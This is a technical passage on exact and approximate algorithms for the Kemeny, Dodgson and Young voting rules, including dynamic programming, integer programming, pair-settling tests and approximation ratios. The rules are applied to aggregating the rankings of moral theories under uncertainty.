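Brute force on 20 options would go through about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, but most of that work is repetition. The best order for the bottom ten options, for example, does not depend on the order of the top ten. Dynamic programming avoids the repetition by solving each smaller problem once and storing the answer. For every set S of options, let T(S) be the lowest Kemeny cost of any ranking of those options alone. Some option x has to come first, so

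T(S) = min [ T(S without x) + Σ n(y, x) ],

where the minimum runs over the options x in S, the sum runs over the other options y in S, and n(y, x) is the number of voters who prefer y to x.

In the Hiring Decision, A beats B by 7 to 3, B beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats A by 7 to 3. The best ranking of A and B alone therefore overrides 3 preferences, the best ranking of B and C overrides 4, and the best ranking of A and C overrides 3. Putting A first overrides the three voters who prefer B to A and the seven who prefer C to A. Ranking B and C below A overrides at least 4 more preferences, for a total of 14. Putting B first overrides 7 + 4 + 3 = 14 preferences, and putting C first overrides 3 + 6 + 3 = 12, so C wins.

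This method's running time grows as 2^m × m² × n for m options and n voters (Betzler, Fellows and colleagues, *Computing Kemeny Rankings, Parameterized by the Average KT-Distance*). Twenty options have 1,048,576 subsets, and filling in the table takes about 100 million additions, which a laptop can do in about a second. Each extra option doubles the number of subsets. In *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, Bredereck (2009) used this method to find exact rankings for real data with up to 30 options, such as motor-racing results. Forty options have about a trillion subsets, and the table would take up several terabytes.

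The number of voters hardly matters, because the method uses the ballots only once, to count the head-to-head results. Credences can replace these counts, so the method can also handle unequal weights. The table can also reveal ties if it stores every option that reaches the minimum at each step. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) uses a similar table to find several different optimal or nearly optimal rankings, which would help an official who has to explain how close the result was.

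### Few options, few voters or similar voters

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in a time that grows faster than a polynomial only in one feature of the input, called the parameter. The running time is then some function of the parameter multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input. Kemeny's rule is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of options but, unless P equals NP, not in the number of voters, because the problem is already NP-hard with three voters.

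Betzler and colleagues also found a method that is fast when the voters' rankings are similar. Let d be the average Kendall tau distance between two voters' rankings, rounded up. In every Kemeny ranking, each option is less than d places from its average position on the ballots. To prove this, they show that at least one voter's ranking has a total distance of less than d × n from the n ballots, so a Kemeny ranking, which minimizes this total, does too. Moving an option by k places takes at least k swaps, so a ranking that puts some option d or more places from its average position has a total distance of at least d × n and can't be a Kemeny ranking.

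It follows that at most 4d options can occupy any given position. The method considers only subsets of these, so its running time grows as 16^d, which equals 2^(4d). It is therefore faster than the table of all subsets only if d is less than a quarter of the number of options. With 40 options, two voters would have to disagree, on average, on fewer than 10 of the 780 pairs. Judges scoring the same competition might agree that closely, but moral theories probably would not on any set of acts that is hard to choose between.

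Bredereck gives an algorithm whose running time grows as 1.5079^k, where k is the Kemeny cost of the best ranking, but k can be too large for the algorithm to be useful. For three random rankings of 20 options, k is typically above 140, so the algorithm would take about 10²⁵ steps, far more than brute force.

Dodgson's and Young's rules are easy to compute for any fixed number of options. With five options there are only 120 possible ballots, so computing a Young score means choosing 120 whole numbers, one for how many voters to keep with each ballot. A Dodgson score requires 240, which specify how many voters with each ballot move the option up one place, two places and so on. Hendrik Lenstra showed in 1983 that problems of this kind can be solved in polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed. Homan and Hemaspaandra explain in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm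 for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners* (2005) that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick applied this result to Dodgson's rule.

Both rules are also easy to compute for a fixed number of voters, but as that number rises, a simple search slows down much faster for Dodgson's rule than for Young's. Twenty voters form about a million groups, so checking every group for Young's rule is still manageable. For Dodgson's rule, the search tries every position for an option on every ballot. This works with three voters, but 20 ballots with 100 places each would take up to 100²⁰ steps, which is infeasible.

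### Integer programming

For Kemeny votes with more than about 30 options, the usual exact method is integer programming. For each pair of options, let c(x, y) be 1 if the ranking puts x above y, and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises the total

Σ [ c(x, y) × n(y, x) + c(y, x) × n(x, y) ]

over all pairs, subject to two conditions:

c(x, y) + c(y, x) = 1 for every pair, and

c(x, y) + c(y, z) + c(z, x) ≥ 1 for every three options.

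The second condition forbids cycles. If all three of its terms were 0, y would be above x, x above z, and z above y. Forbidding three-way cycles also rules out longer ones.

| Options | Rankings | Subsets | Cycle conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1,024 | 240 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 million | 2,280 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 1.1 billion | 8,120 |
| 100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 323,400 |

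The number of conditions grows slowly, but it does not determine the running time. A solver first allows fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an easy linear program. If the solution contains only zeros and ones, it is a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise the solver must tighten the conditions or split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Researchers have been testing exact and heuristic methods for more than twenty years. Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam published an early study of exact search in 2006. Ali and Meilă compared 104 algorithms in 2012, according to Xia and Zheng's *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020).

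### Settling pairs before the search

*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) presents techniques that shrink the problem before the solver starts. One builds on a theorem Truchon proved in 1998. If the options divide into blocks, and every option in a higher block beats every option in a lower one, then every Kemeny ranking keeps the blocks in that order. The solver can therefore treat each block as a separate, smaller vote.

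Their other technique settles individual pairs. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but a ranking puts y above x with some other options in between. Moving y to just below x gains x's margin over y, but it loses the margins of y over the options in between. Moving x to just above y gains the same margin, but it loses the margins of the options in between over x. If at least one of these moves lowers the cost whatever stands in between, x must be above y in every Kemeny ranking. Writing δ(x, y) for the majority margin of x over y, Phung and Hamel prove that this holds whenever

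δ(x, y) > min Σ max(0, α δ(y, z) + (1 − α) δ(z, x)),

where the sum runs over every option z that could stand between y and x, and the minimum is over all α from 0 to 1.

This test solves the Hiring Decision without any search. If a ranking puts A above C, swapping them improves it unless B is between them. In that case, the ranking is A, B, C, and moving C to the top gains C's margin of 4 over A and loses B's margin of 2 over C, so C must be above A. Similarly, moving B from the top of B, C, A to the bottom gains A's margin of 4 over B and loses B's margin of 2 over C, so A must be above B. The best ranking is therefore C, A, B.

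Each settled pair leaves fewer options that could rank between the members of other pairs, so repeating the test often settles more pairs. When it settles every pair, the list of inequalities is also a short proof that the ranking is optimal, which the town in the flood-defence example needed. The test uses only whole numbers, so it avoids the rounding errors that Phung and Hamel say sometimes cause commercial solvers to return slightly suboptimal rankings.

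The method was tested on a laptop with Gurobi, a commercial solver, with a limit of five minutes of solving time per vote. The votes came from PrefLib, a public library of real preference data. More than 5,300 of them had at least 20 options and a block of at least three options that could not be split using Truchon's theorem. Only four of these exceeded the time limit. The table shows average times for the votes in which voters disagreed most.

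| Options | Number of votes | Blocks and settled pairs | Blocks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | 6 | 0.3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 81 to 120 | 51 | 0.9 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 121 to 160 | 36 | 2 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 161 to 700 | 199 | 2 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 321 to 1,080 | 569 | 4 seconds | not tested |

The last row contains votes with a block of more than 200 options, and the other rows contain votes without one. Averages can hide slow cases, but these results are strong evidence against treating the three-voter theorem as a practical barrier. The votes with 321 to 1,080 options and large blocks had only 15 voters on average, so they roughly resembled a decision under moral uncertainty, with few voters and many options.

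Phung and Hamel also generated 2,400 artificial votes with 100 options and between 5 and 20 voters, using the model of noisy judges that justifies Kemeny's rule. In the noisiest setting, voters put two neighbouring options in the correct order only 50.5% of the time. Only four votes exceeded the limit, all in this setting and with five voters. These votes were not completely random, because voters in this model are more reliable when two options are further apart in the correct ranking. On average, a voter in the noisiest setting disagrees with the correct ranking on about 39% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

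Settling most pairs does not always break a vote into smaller ones. With 500 options, ten voters and somewhat less noise, the method settled about 95% of pairs in under a second, but the largest block still contained 498 options on average. For very large votes, *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) uses approximate rankings, many of which proved to be optimal in its tests.

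The later paper also covers votes in which the order of some pairs is fixed, whatever the majority prefers. For example, a public authority might have to rank protecting a hospital above protecting a golf course. Such requirements can shrink the search, but Phung and Hamel observe that the problem becomes much harder when no Kemeny ranking of the original vote satisfies them all.

### Votes without cycles

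Some kinds of disagreement cannot produce majority cycles. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys these cases. Duncan Black described the best known, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. The options lie on a line, such as giving away 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of one's income, and each voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

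Ballots that fit a line produce no majority cycles. Of any three options on the line, no voter ranks the middle one last. In a cycle of the three, a majority would prefer one outer option to the other, and a majority would prefer that second outer option to the middle one. Any two majorities share a voter, and that voter would rank the middle option last, which is impossible. With an odd number of voters, the Kemeny ranking is therefore the order of the majority results. Elkind and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that checks whether a set of ballots fits some line, so nobody has to know the line in advance.

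Voters can also be arranged along a line. Suppose moral theories differ only in how much weight they give to welfare compared with rights. As this weight rises, each pair of acts changes order at most once, so the theories that prefer one act to the other are all at one end of the line. Any such group with most of the credence must include the credence-weighted median theory, so that theory's ranking is the Kemeny ranking. This arrangement seems plausible for variants of one moral view, but less so for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and an ethics of care, which differ in more than one respect.

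The guarantee fails when single-peakedness is extended to more dimensions. Elkind and colleagues prove that every possible set of ballots on up to 16 options fits a three-dimensional version of the condition, so with that few options it doesn't rule out cycles.

Elkind and colleagues cite five studies, published between 1970 and 1998, that suggest cycles are rare in real elections. Without a cycle or a tie, there is always a Condorcet winner. But this finding may not hold for long lists of options. Three random rankings of three options have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, but 20 options contain 1,140 groups of three, so three random rankings of them contain about 63 such cycles on average. Real rankings of many options can also contain many cycles or ties, as in the PrefLib votes with large blocks.

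An agent that needs only one act may be able to avoid the hard computation. A Condorcet winner can exist even if the options below it form cycles, and the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules all elect it. It is therefore sensible to check for one before starting a solver.

### A Dodgson algorithm with certified answers

Homan and Hemaspaandra describe a fast algorithm for Dodgson scores that labels each answer "definitely" or "maybe". To score an option x, the algorithm counts how many more votes x needs against each rival and on how many ballots that rival is directly above x. Swapping the two on such a ballot gains x one of the missing votes. Each ballot has at most one option directly above x, so swaps against different rivals never need the same ballot. If there are enough of these ballots for every rival, the Dodgson score is exactly the total number of missing votes, because no single swap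 can gain more than one. The algorithm labels its answer "definitely" in this case and "maybe" if there are too few ballots.

In the Hiring Decision, C needs two more votes against B, and six voters rank B directly above C, so C's score is definitely two. The algorithm also labels the scores of A and B "definitely". In Brandt's example with 29 voters, D needs one more vote against C, but nobody ranks C directly above D. The algorithm can therefore only return "maybe" for D, although D is the Dodgson winner.

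Homan and Hemaspaandra prove that if every ranking is equally likely and the voters are independent, the probability that any option in the election gets a "maybe" is less than

2(m² − m) × e^(−n/(8m²)).

With five options and 2,000 voters, the formula gives less than 0.2%. With 20 options, it takes about 40,000 voters to get below 0.3%. For ten voters, the formula gives a number greater than one, so it guarantees nothing.

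Real voters are neither random nor independent, so the algorithm may succeed less often in practice. But any answer it labels "definitely" is correct regardless of how the votes arose, and anyone can check it by counting ballots. McCabe-Dansted, Pritchard and Slinko independently found a very similar method that doesn't label its answers.

### Does hardness survive random noise?

The hardness proofs use carefully constructed elections, so small changes might make them easy to solve. Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced, tests this by letting an adversary choose the worst possible input, adding random noise, and measuring the average running time over the noise. It explained why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice although it can take exponential time in the worst case.

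The result for Kemeny's rule is less encouraging. Xia and Zheng let the adversary choose a probability distribution over rankings for each voter, and the voter's ballot is drawn at random from it. They prove that for a broad class of such distributions, including the noisy-judge model, no algorithm finds a Kemeny ranking in polynomial time on average unless NP = RP. RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP.

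The problem remains hard with noisy ballots because the noise largely cancels out in a large electorate, so an adversary with enough voters can still produce almost any pattern of majority margins. But in the noisy-judge model, the number of voters the proof requires grows as the eleventh power of the number of options. For 20 options, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ voters, some 25,000 times the population of the Earth. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that noise alone makes a vote fast to solve, but it is not evidence that a noisy vote of realistic size is slow to solve.

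Betzler and colleagues developed a method for voters with similar rankings. Xia and Zheng also show that this method runs in polynomial time with high probability if each ballot is a noisy version of an underlying ranking, the underlying rankings are similar on average, and the noise is small enough.

Whether an algorithm counts as efficient also depends on the definition of smoothed polynomial time. Under Bläser and Manthey's alternative definition, even a brute-force search through all the rankings is efficient for the noisy-judge model. Xia and Zheng conclude that this definition may not suit voting.

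*Beyond the Worst Case* (Xia and Zheng, 2022) examines the other two rules, Dodgson and Young. One of its models assumes that voters rank a few favourites reliably and the rest more or less at random. Computing Dodgson and Young scores is still hard under this assumption, unless NP equals the complexity class ZPP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. It remains hard because an adversary can place a hard election among the favourites, and the random options ranked below them don't affect it.

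In another of their models, each voter submits either a completely random ranking or one chosen by an adversary. With 20 options, the ranking is random 95% of the time, and this share rises towards 100% as the number of options grows. Checking whether any ranking has a Kemeny cost below a given limit is still hard in this model, but the algorithm with certified answers computes Dodgson scores with high probability, provided that voters greatly outnumber options.

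### A few theories or thousands of people

The success rate of the Dodgson algorithm and the smoothed hardness of Kemeny's rule are results about random votes, so they have little bearing on a handful of moral theories. A theory's ranking follows from its principles, not from chance, and there are too few theories for noise to cancel out. The difficulty depends on the number of acts. An agent with three theories and 20 acts can find the Kemeny ranking in about a second, whatever its credences. With several hundred acts, integer programming will probably work, although the PrefLib data are not moral rankings and may have different patterns of disagreement.

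Acts that every theory condemns don't prevent an exact solution, though adding them can leave a hard problem just as hard. If they lose to all the serious options, Truchon's theorem lets us separate them immediately, and the difficulty depends only on the largest remaining block.

When thousands of stakeholders vote, they usually have few options. As Bredereck observes, people may be unable or unwilling to rank a long list, such as a hundred job applicants. If residents rank five proposals, all three rules are easy to compute, and counting the ballots takes longer than finding the winner. The assumption that voters are independent is doubtful here, because neighbours talk to one another and read the same news. Dependence among voters affects how often the Dodgson algorithm succeeds, but its certified answers are still correct.

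Long rankings for thousands of people are more likely to be predicted by a model than collected directly. The number of voters still does not slow down integer programming, which uses only the head-to-head totals. If several hundred options form one large block and the solver runs out of time, it normally still has the best ranking it has found and a lower bound on how much any other ranking must disagree with the votes.

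## How good are approximation algorithms, and what do they get wrong?

When a vote is too large for an exact solver, an approximation algorithm can still find a ranking quickly. Its approximation ratio limits how much worse than optimal that ranking can be, whatever the votes are. If an algorithm for Kemeny's rule has a ratio of 2, its ranking never has more than twice the lowest possible Kemeny score.

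### Adopting one voter's ranking

The simplest method computes the Kemeny score of each voter's ranking and adopts the ranking with the lowest score. With n equally weighted voters, its approximation ratio is 2(1 − 1/n).

To prove this, let r* be a Kemeny ranking with cost K*, and let j be the voter whose ranking is closest to r*, at distance d. Kendall tau distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third ranking is never shorter than the direct route. So the distance from j's ranking to another voter's is at most d plus the distance from r* to that voter's. Adding this up over the n − 1 other voters, the cost of j's ranking is at most

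(n − 1)d + (K* − d) = K* + (n − 2)d.

The closest voter to r*, j, is no further from it than the average voter, so d is at most K*/n and the total distance from j's ballot to the others is at most 2(1 − 1/n)K*. The method doesn't require knowing r*, because the ballot with the smallest total distance has a total no larger than j's.

The approximation ratio is 1 for two voters, which fits the earlier result that either voter's ranking is then a Kemeny ranking. For three equally weighted moral theories the ratio is 4/3, so an agent can meet the guarantee by following one theory and ignoring the other two.

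Suppose three theories rank six acts and almost agree on the order a, b, c, d, e, f. One theory swaps a and b, another swaps c and d, and the third swaps e and f. The Kemeny ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f, which has 3 pairwise disagreements with the theories in total, although no theory holds it. Each theory's own ranking differs from each of the other two on two pairs, so it has 4 disagreements, 4/3 of the optimum. The theories' rankings all tie, and if the agent adopts the one that starts with b, it does b although two of the three theories prefer a.

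If the credences are unequal and none exceeds 50%, the same proof gives a ratio of 2(1 − w), where w is the credence in the theory closest to the Kemeny ranking. For credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, the ratio is at most 1.5, the value when w is 25%.

### Sorting by places or by wins

Other methods build a new ranking. Spearman's footrule measures the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each option moves. Between ABC and CBA, A and C each move two places and B doesn't move, so the footrule distance is 4, while the Kendall tau distance is 3. The footrule distance is always at least the Kendall tau distance and at most twice that distance.

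The ranking with the lowest total footrule distance to the ballots is easy to find. The cost of putting an option in third place does not depend on where the other options go, so the task is to match options to places, like workers to jobs, and fast algorithms for that exist. Call this ranking f, and write F for a ranking's total footrule distance to the ballots and K for its Kemeny cost. Then

K(f) ≤ F(f) ≤ F(r*) ≤ 2K(r*),

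so the method has a ratio of 2.

Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, analyse an even simpler algorithm, which adds up the votes each option wins in all its head-to-head contests and sorts the options by the total. This gives the same order as the Borda rule, and they prove that its approximation ratio is 5.

The proof uses each option's average place on the ballots. For any ranking r, let G(r) be the sum, over all options, of the gap between the option's place in r and its average place. G(r) is at most the average footrule distance from r to a ballot, and so at most twice the average Kendall tau distance. Sorting by votes won is the same as sorting by average place, which makes G as small as possible. If b is the resulting ranking and k* is the Kemeny cost per voter of r*, the footrule distance between b and r* is therefore at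 most

G(b) + G(r*) ≤ 2G(r*) ≤ 4k*.

The costs per voter of two rankings never differ by more than the footrule distance between them, so b costs at most 5k*.

Coppersmith and colleagues also construct round-robin tournaments in which this method's result gets arbitrarily close to five times the optimum, no matter how it breaks ties. But every contest in these tournaments is all or nothing. In an election, this would require voters to agree unanimously on every pair, and unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle, so the worst case for real ballots may be less than five times the optimum.

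The Copeland method ranks options by the number of contests they win, ignoring the sizes of the majorities. Phung and Hamel give its ratio as 4 for votes. It also always ranks a Condorcet winner first, since that option wins every contest. Adding up votes doesn't guarantee this. If three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins seven votes in its contests and A only six. Adding up votes therefore gives the ranking B, A, C, with a Kemeny cost of 5, while Copeland gives A, B, C, with a cost of 4. In Phung and Hamel's experiments, Copeland rankings also tended to have lower Kemeny costs than rankings made by adding up votes.

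### Random pivots and ever closer rankings

Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman designed KwikSort, which resembles the sorting algorithm quicksort. It picks a random option as the pivot, places the options that beat the pivot above it and the others below it, then repeats the procedure within each group.

In the Hiring Decision, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With A as the pivot, KwikSort returns the Kemeny ranking C, A, B, which has a Kemeny score of 12. With B it returns A, B, C, and with C it returns B, C, A, both of which score 14. The average score is 13⅓, about 11% above the minimum. But the pivot is drawn at random, so each applicant has a one in three chance of getting the job, and the draw has nothing to do with the moral theories.

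KwikSort's average ratio for votes is at most 2. It overrides a majority only when the pivot forms a cycle with the two options concerned, and each option in a cycle is equally likely to become the pivot. No voter can agree with all three majorities in a cycle, so the three majorities contain at most two votes per voter and the three minorities contain at least one. KwikSort therefore overrides, on average, at most twice as many votes as the minorities contain. No ranking can override fewer votes than the minorities contain.

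KwikSort's ratio is 3 in round-robin tournaments. A more elaborate version first solves the linear program behind the exact methods, allowing fractional answers. If the solution puts option x above the pivot to degree 0.7, the algorithm places x above the pivot with a probability of 70%, whatever the majority prefers. Coppersmith and colleagues give 2.5 as the best ratio that randomised methods had reached for tournaments, and 3 as the best for deterministic ones. The deterministic algorithm, by Anke van Zuylen, uses the linear program to choose the pivot. The ratios for the versions with linear programming were at first conjectures based on numerical evidence. *Proofs of Conjectures in "Aggregating Inconsistent Information"* (Newman, Ailon and Charikar, 2005) proved them.

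For votes, Ailon and colleagues achieved an approximation ratio of 11/7, about 1.57, with a more complex randomised algorithm, according to *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* (Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues, 2012). Adopting the ballot that has the least total disagreement with the others guarantees a better ratio when there are three voters (1.33) or four (1.5).

| Method | Guaranteed ratio for votes | Condorcet winner always first? | Random? |
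|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest ballot | 2(1 − 1/n) | No | No |
| Footrule | 2 | No | No |
| Votes won (Borda order) | 5 | No | No |
| Contests won (Copeland) | 4 | Yes | No |
| KwikSort | 2 on average | Yes | Yes |

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) showed that for every approximation ratio above 1, such as 1.1 or 1.01, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves it. Their main problem is to rank the players in a chess tournament so that there are as few upsets as possible, meaning games that the lower-ranked player won. A weighted version of the method covers Kemeny's rule.

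This is consistent with the hardness theorem. Kemeny scores are whole numbers, so if the lowest score is 1,000, an algorithm that guarantees a ratio below 1.001 must return an exact answer. But the running time grows steeply as the permitted error shrinks, and larger votes would need an even smaller error to guarantee an exact answer.

### What a ranking within 2% of the best can get wrong

Suppose 51 voters prefer A to B and 50 prefer B to A. Ranking A first contradicts 50 voters and ranking B first contradicts 51, so the wrong ranking is within 2% of the optimum. An algorithm with an approximation ratio of 1.02 may therefore rank B first, even though most voters prefer A.

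More options can make this worse. If 51 voters rank 20 options from 1 to 20 and the other 50 rank them in reverse, the Kemeny ranking has 50 × 190 = 9,500 pairwise disagreements with the voters. Its complete reversal has 51 × 190 = 9,690. Every ranking has at most 2% more disagreements than the best one, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any of them.

An approximation algorithm can misorder even a pair on which all the voters agree, not just pairs on which they are almost evenly split. Suppose all 101 voters put A first and B second, and are split 51 to 50, as before, over the order of 18 other options. The Kemeny ranking then has 50 × 153 = 7,650 pairwise disagreements with the voters. Swapping A and B adds 101, or 1.3%, so a method with a 2% guarantee could elect B although every voter prefers A. The guarantee applies to the total over all pairs, and the disputes lower down make that total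 so large that reversing a unanimous preference at the top hardly changes it, even though an agent that has to act cares mostly about the top.

The percentage also depends on which disagreements we count. As Peters notes, the best ranking stays the same if we leave out the disagreements that no ranking can avoid and count only the majority margins that a ranking overrides. Ranking A first then scores 0 and ranking B first scores 1, so ranking B first is infinitely worse instead of 2% worse.

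Under the stricter count, any method with a finite ratio would have to find a Kemeny ranking whenever the majorities form no cycle, because the minimum count is then zero and only zero is within a fixed multiple of zero. But the stricter count is harder to approximate, because it turns the task into the general feedback arc set problem. Coppersmith and colleagues report a ratio for that problem that grows with the number of options m, roughly as log m × log log m. No polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the problem's optimum unless P = NP. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme relies on including the unavoidable disagreements in the total.

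Repeatedly swapping adjacent options whenever a majority prefers the lower one, until no such pairs remain, removes many of the errors. Each swap reduces the total disagreement with the input rankings, so the approximation ratio can only improve, and the process ends after a polynomial number of swaps. A Condorcet winner must then be first, for the same reason that it comes first in a Kemeny ranking. These swaps put A back above B in all the examples with 101 voters. They also turn b, a, c, d, e, f, the ranking from one of the three moral theories, into the Kemeny ranking.

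The repair cannot find the best way to break a cycle. In the Hiring Decision, it leaves the ranking A, B, C unchanged because majorities prefer A to B and B to C, so the job can still go to A instead of C.

### Legal requirements and gradual ratings

Phung and Hamel adapt the Copeland method to votes in which outside requirements fix the order of some pairs. An option gets one point for each rival that a requirement places below it, and one for each rival it beats where no requirement fixes the order. Sorting by points gives a ranking whose total disagreement with the votes is at most four times the minimum possible for a ranking that meets the requirements. The factor is nine for weighted tournaments, whose head-to-head results need not come from any set of ballots. If the requirements are compatible with some Kemeny ranking of the original vote, a Condorcet winner still comes first, and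 an option that loses to all others comes last.

However, the point system can produce a ranking that violates the requirements when they conflict with the votes. Suppose every voter ranks a golf course first, then a park, a quay and a hospital, and the law requires the authority to protect the hospital before the golf course. The golf course gets two points for beating the park and the quay, and the hospital gets one for the legal requirement, so the golf course still ranks above the hospital. The ratio still holds because it limits only how many votes the ranking overrides, and breaking the law overrides fewer of them. An authority that used this method would have to check the requirement separately.

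For large votes, Phung and Hamel also divide the options into blocks, using a relaxed version of their test for settling pairs. The greedy form of the test accepts a pair even when the evidence is balanced, and does not check whether any Kemeny ranking satisfies all the accepted pairs. An exact method then orders each block up to a chosen size, and larger blocks are ordered randomly. Many of the resulting rankings were optimal in tests. But when Akbari and Escobedo introduced this kind of partitioning in 2023, they left open whether it has a constant approximation ratio. Ordering by votes won has a proven ratio of 5 but often does worse in practice, so a proven ratio is a poor guide to choosing a method.

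A different approach replaces the ranking with numbers. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each option x a rating θ(x) and ranks the options by their ratings. The Kemeny cost jumps whenever two ratings change order, so it provides no slope to follow. The method therefore uses a smooth curve in place of the jump and minimises

Σ n(y, x) × s((θ(x) − θ(y))/τ),

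where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of options, n(y, x) is the number of voters who prefer y to x, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises gradually from 0 to 1. The number τ sets how gradual the change is. If x is far ahead of y, the term is close to n(y, x), the full penalty for overriding those voters. If x is far behind, the term is close to zero.

Gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, can then lower the total step by step. If all the ratings start out equal, the first step changes each one in proportion to the option's Borda score, and later steps can depart from the Borda order. In the vote with a 51 to 50 split, the total falls as A moves further ahead of B, so A comes first. Phung and Hamel list the method among the few approximations that always put a Condorcet winner first. This guarantee applies to the ratings with the lowest total, but gradient descent can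 stop at ratings that no small change improves, even though better ones exist.

### Logarithmic ratios for Dodgson, none for Young

Approximating Dodgson's rule means estimating the Dodgson score of each option. Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues' greedy algorithm moves an option x up the ballots in stages. At each stage it makes the move with the fewest places climbed per rival passed, counting only rivals that x does not yet beat. It stops when x beats every rival.

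One of their examples has three voters and eleven options. Option x needs two more votes against b and one more against c. The table shows each ballot from the top down to x.

| Voter | Ballot down to x |
|---|---|
| 1 | b, d, e, c, f, x |
| 2 | b, g, h, x |
| 3 | c, b, i, j, k, x |

The algorithm first moves x two places up the first ballot, past c, because this move takes the fewest swaps per useful rival passed. It then moves x three places up the second ballot and four places up the third, passing b each time, for a total of nine swaps. Moving x to the top of the first two ballots would also pass b twice and c once, but in only eight swaps.

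The greedy score is never more than H times the true one, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m − 1) and m is the number of options. H is about 2.1 for five options, 3.5 for 20 and 5.2 for 100.

A linear-programming method has the same ratio. It allows fractional moves, such as half a voter moving x up three places, and finds the combination with the least total movement. It then multiplies that total by H so that the result is never below the true score, which does not affect who wins. The linear-programming score never gets worse when voters move an option up, but the greedy score can. In one example, moving x up two places on each of four ballots worsens its greedy score from 7 to 10, although its true Dodgson score stays at 7.

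No fast algorithm can do much better than these two methods. Caragiannis and colleagues show this using the set cover problem, which is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every element of a list. They turn each set into a voter who ranks the set's elements first, then a long block of filler options, and then an option x. Since x needs one more vote against every element, it has to climb past the filler on enough ballots to reach all the elements. Nearly all of the swaps are with filler, so x's Dodgson score reveals the size of the smallest cover. Unless P = NP, set cover is hard to approximate to within a logarithmic factor, so Dodgson scores are too. On the stronger assumption that some problems in NP can't be solved even in slightly more than polynomial time, no fast algorithm has a ratio below about half the natural logarithm of m, which puts the two methods within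 a factor of two of the best possible.

A good estimate of the scores does not guarantee a good ranking of the options. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether an option is the only Dodgson winner or is in roughly the last 6√m places, where m is the number of options (the last 600 of 10,000, for example). In *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014) reply that the options in such cases have very similar scores, so by Dodgson's own measure it hardly matters which one wins. This is reasonable if the number of swaps measures how good an option is, but it does little for a stakeholder who was promised the Dodgson winner.

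No useful approximation ratio is possible for Young's rule unless P = NP. It is NP-hard even to tell whether an option x has a Young score above zero, and an estimate accurate to within any factor would settle this. Approximation fails because a partial solution may be useless, since removing one more voter can stop x from being the Condorcet winner. Extra swaps in x's favor, as used in Dodgson's rule, never do this.

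The proof can be illustrated with twelve people and a list of possible teams of three, where the question is whether four of the teams include everybody exactly once. The options are the twelve people, x, and a spoiler, s. Each team has a voter who ranks the other nine people above x, and x above the team's own members and s. Three further voters rank s first, x second and all the people below. If four suitable teams exist, their voters and the three further voters form a group of seven in which x beats every other option by four to three. Only the voters for the three teams that a person does not belong to rank that person above x, and only the three further voters rank s above x. If no four suitable teams exist, x is not the Condorcet winner in any group of voters, so its Young score is zero.

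Counting the voters removed, instead of those kept, gives the same winner but a different approximation problem. This problem is nearly as hard to approximate. For any small constant ε > 0, getting within a factor of about n^(1−ε) is NP-hard, where n is the number of voters. These results apply only when there are many voters and many options, so they do not affect an agent with three moral theories, which can compute Young scores exactly.

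### Approximations as voting rules

Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues point out that an approximation algorithm is itself a voting rule if it returns a winner for every set of votes. It can have virtues or faults that the original rule lacks, and one can judge it by the same standards as any other rule.

For Dodgson's rule, every approximation with a finite ratio elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A Condorcet winner has a Dodgson score of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, while every other option has a score of at least one. The 51 to 50 example therefore cannot arise here. Kemeny's rule lacks this guarantee under the usual way of counting, because even the best ranking normally has a positive Kemeny score.

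Dodgson's exact rule is not monotonic, so an option can lose because it gains support. The 2014 paper by Caragiannis and colleagues shows how to design approximations that avoid this. Their first rule is monotonic by construction, because an option wins if it was the Dodgson winner in at least one profile that could be turned into the present one by moving only that option up on some ballots.

Its approximation ratio is 2. When y moves up some ballots, another option z can become easier to elect, because y may no longer be between z and a rival that z needs to pass. This saves at most one swap on each ballot where z has to move up, and z still needs at least one swap on each of those ballots, so its score can fall by at most half. This limits how far apart the scores of the old winner and its new rivals can be.

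No monotonic rule can have a ratio better than 2. In an example with 18 voters and five options, a, b and c need four swaps each, and the other two options need at least 13. Suppose a rule elects a. If two voters move a up one place, a still needs four swaps but c needs only two. A monotonic rule must still elect a, which needs twice as many swaps as c. The same happens if the rule initially elects b or c, and electing either of the other two options gives a worse ratio.

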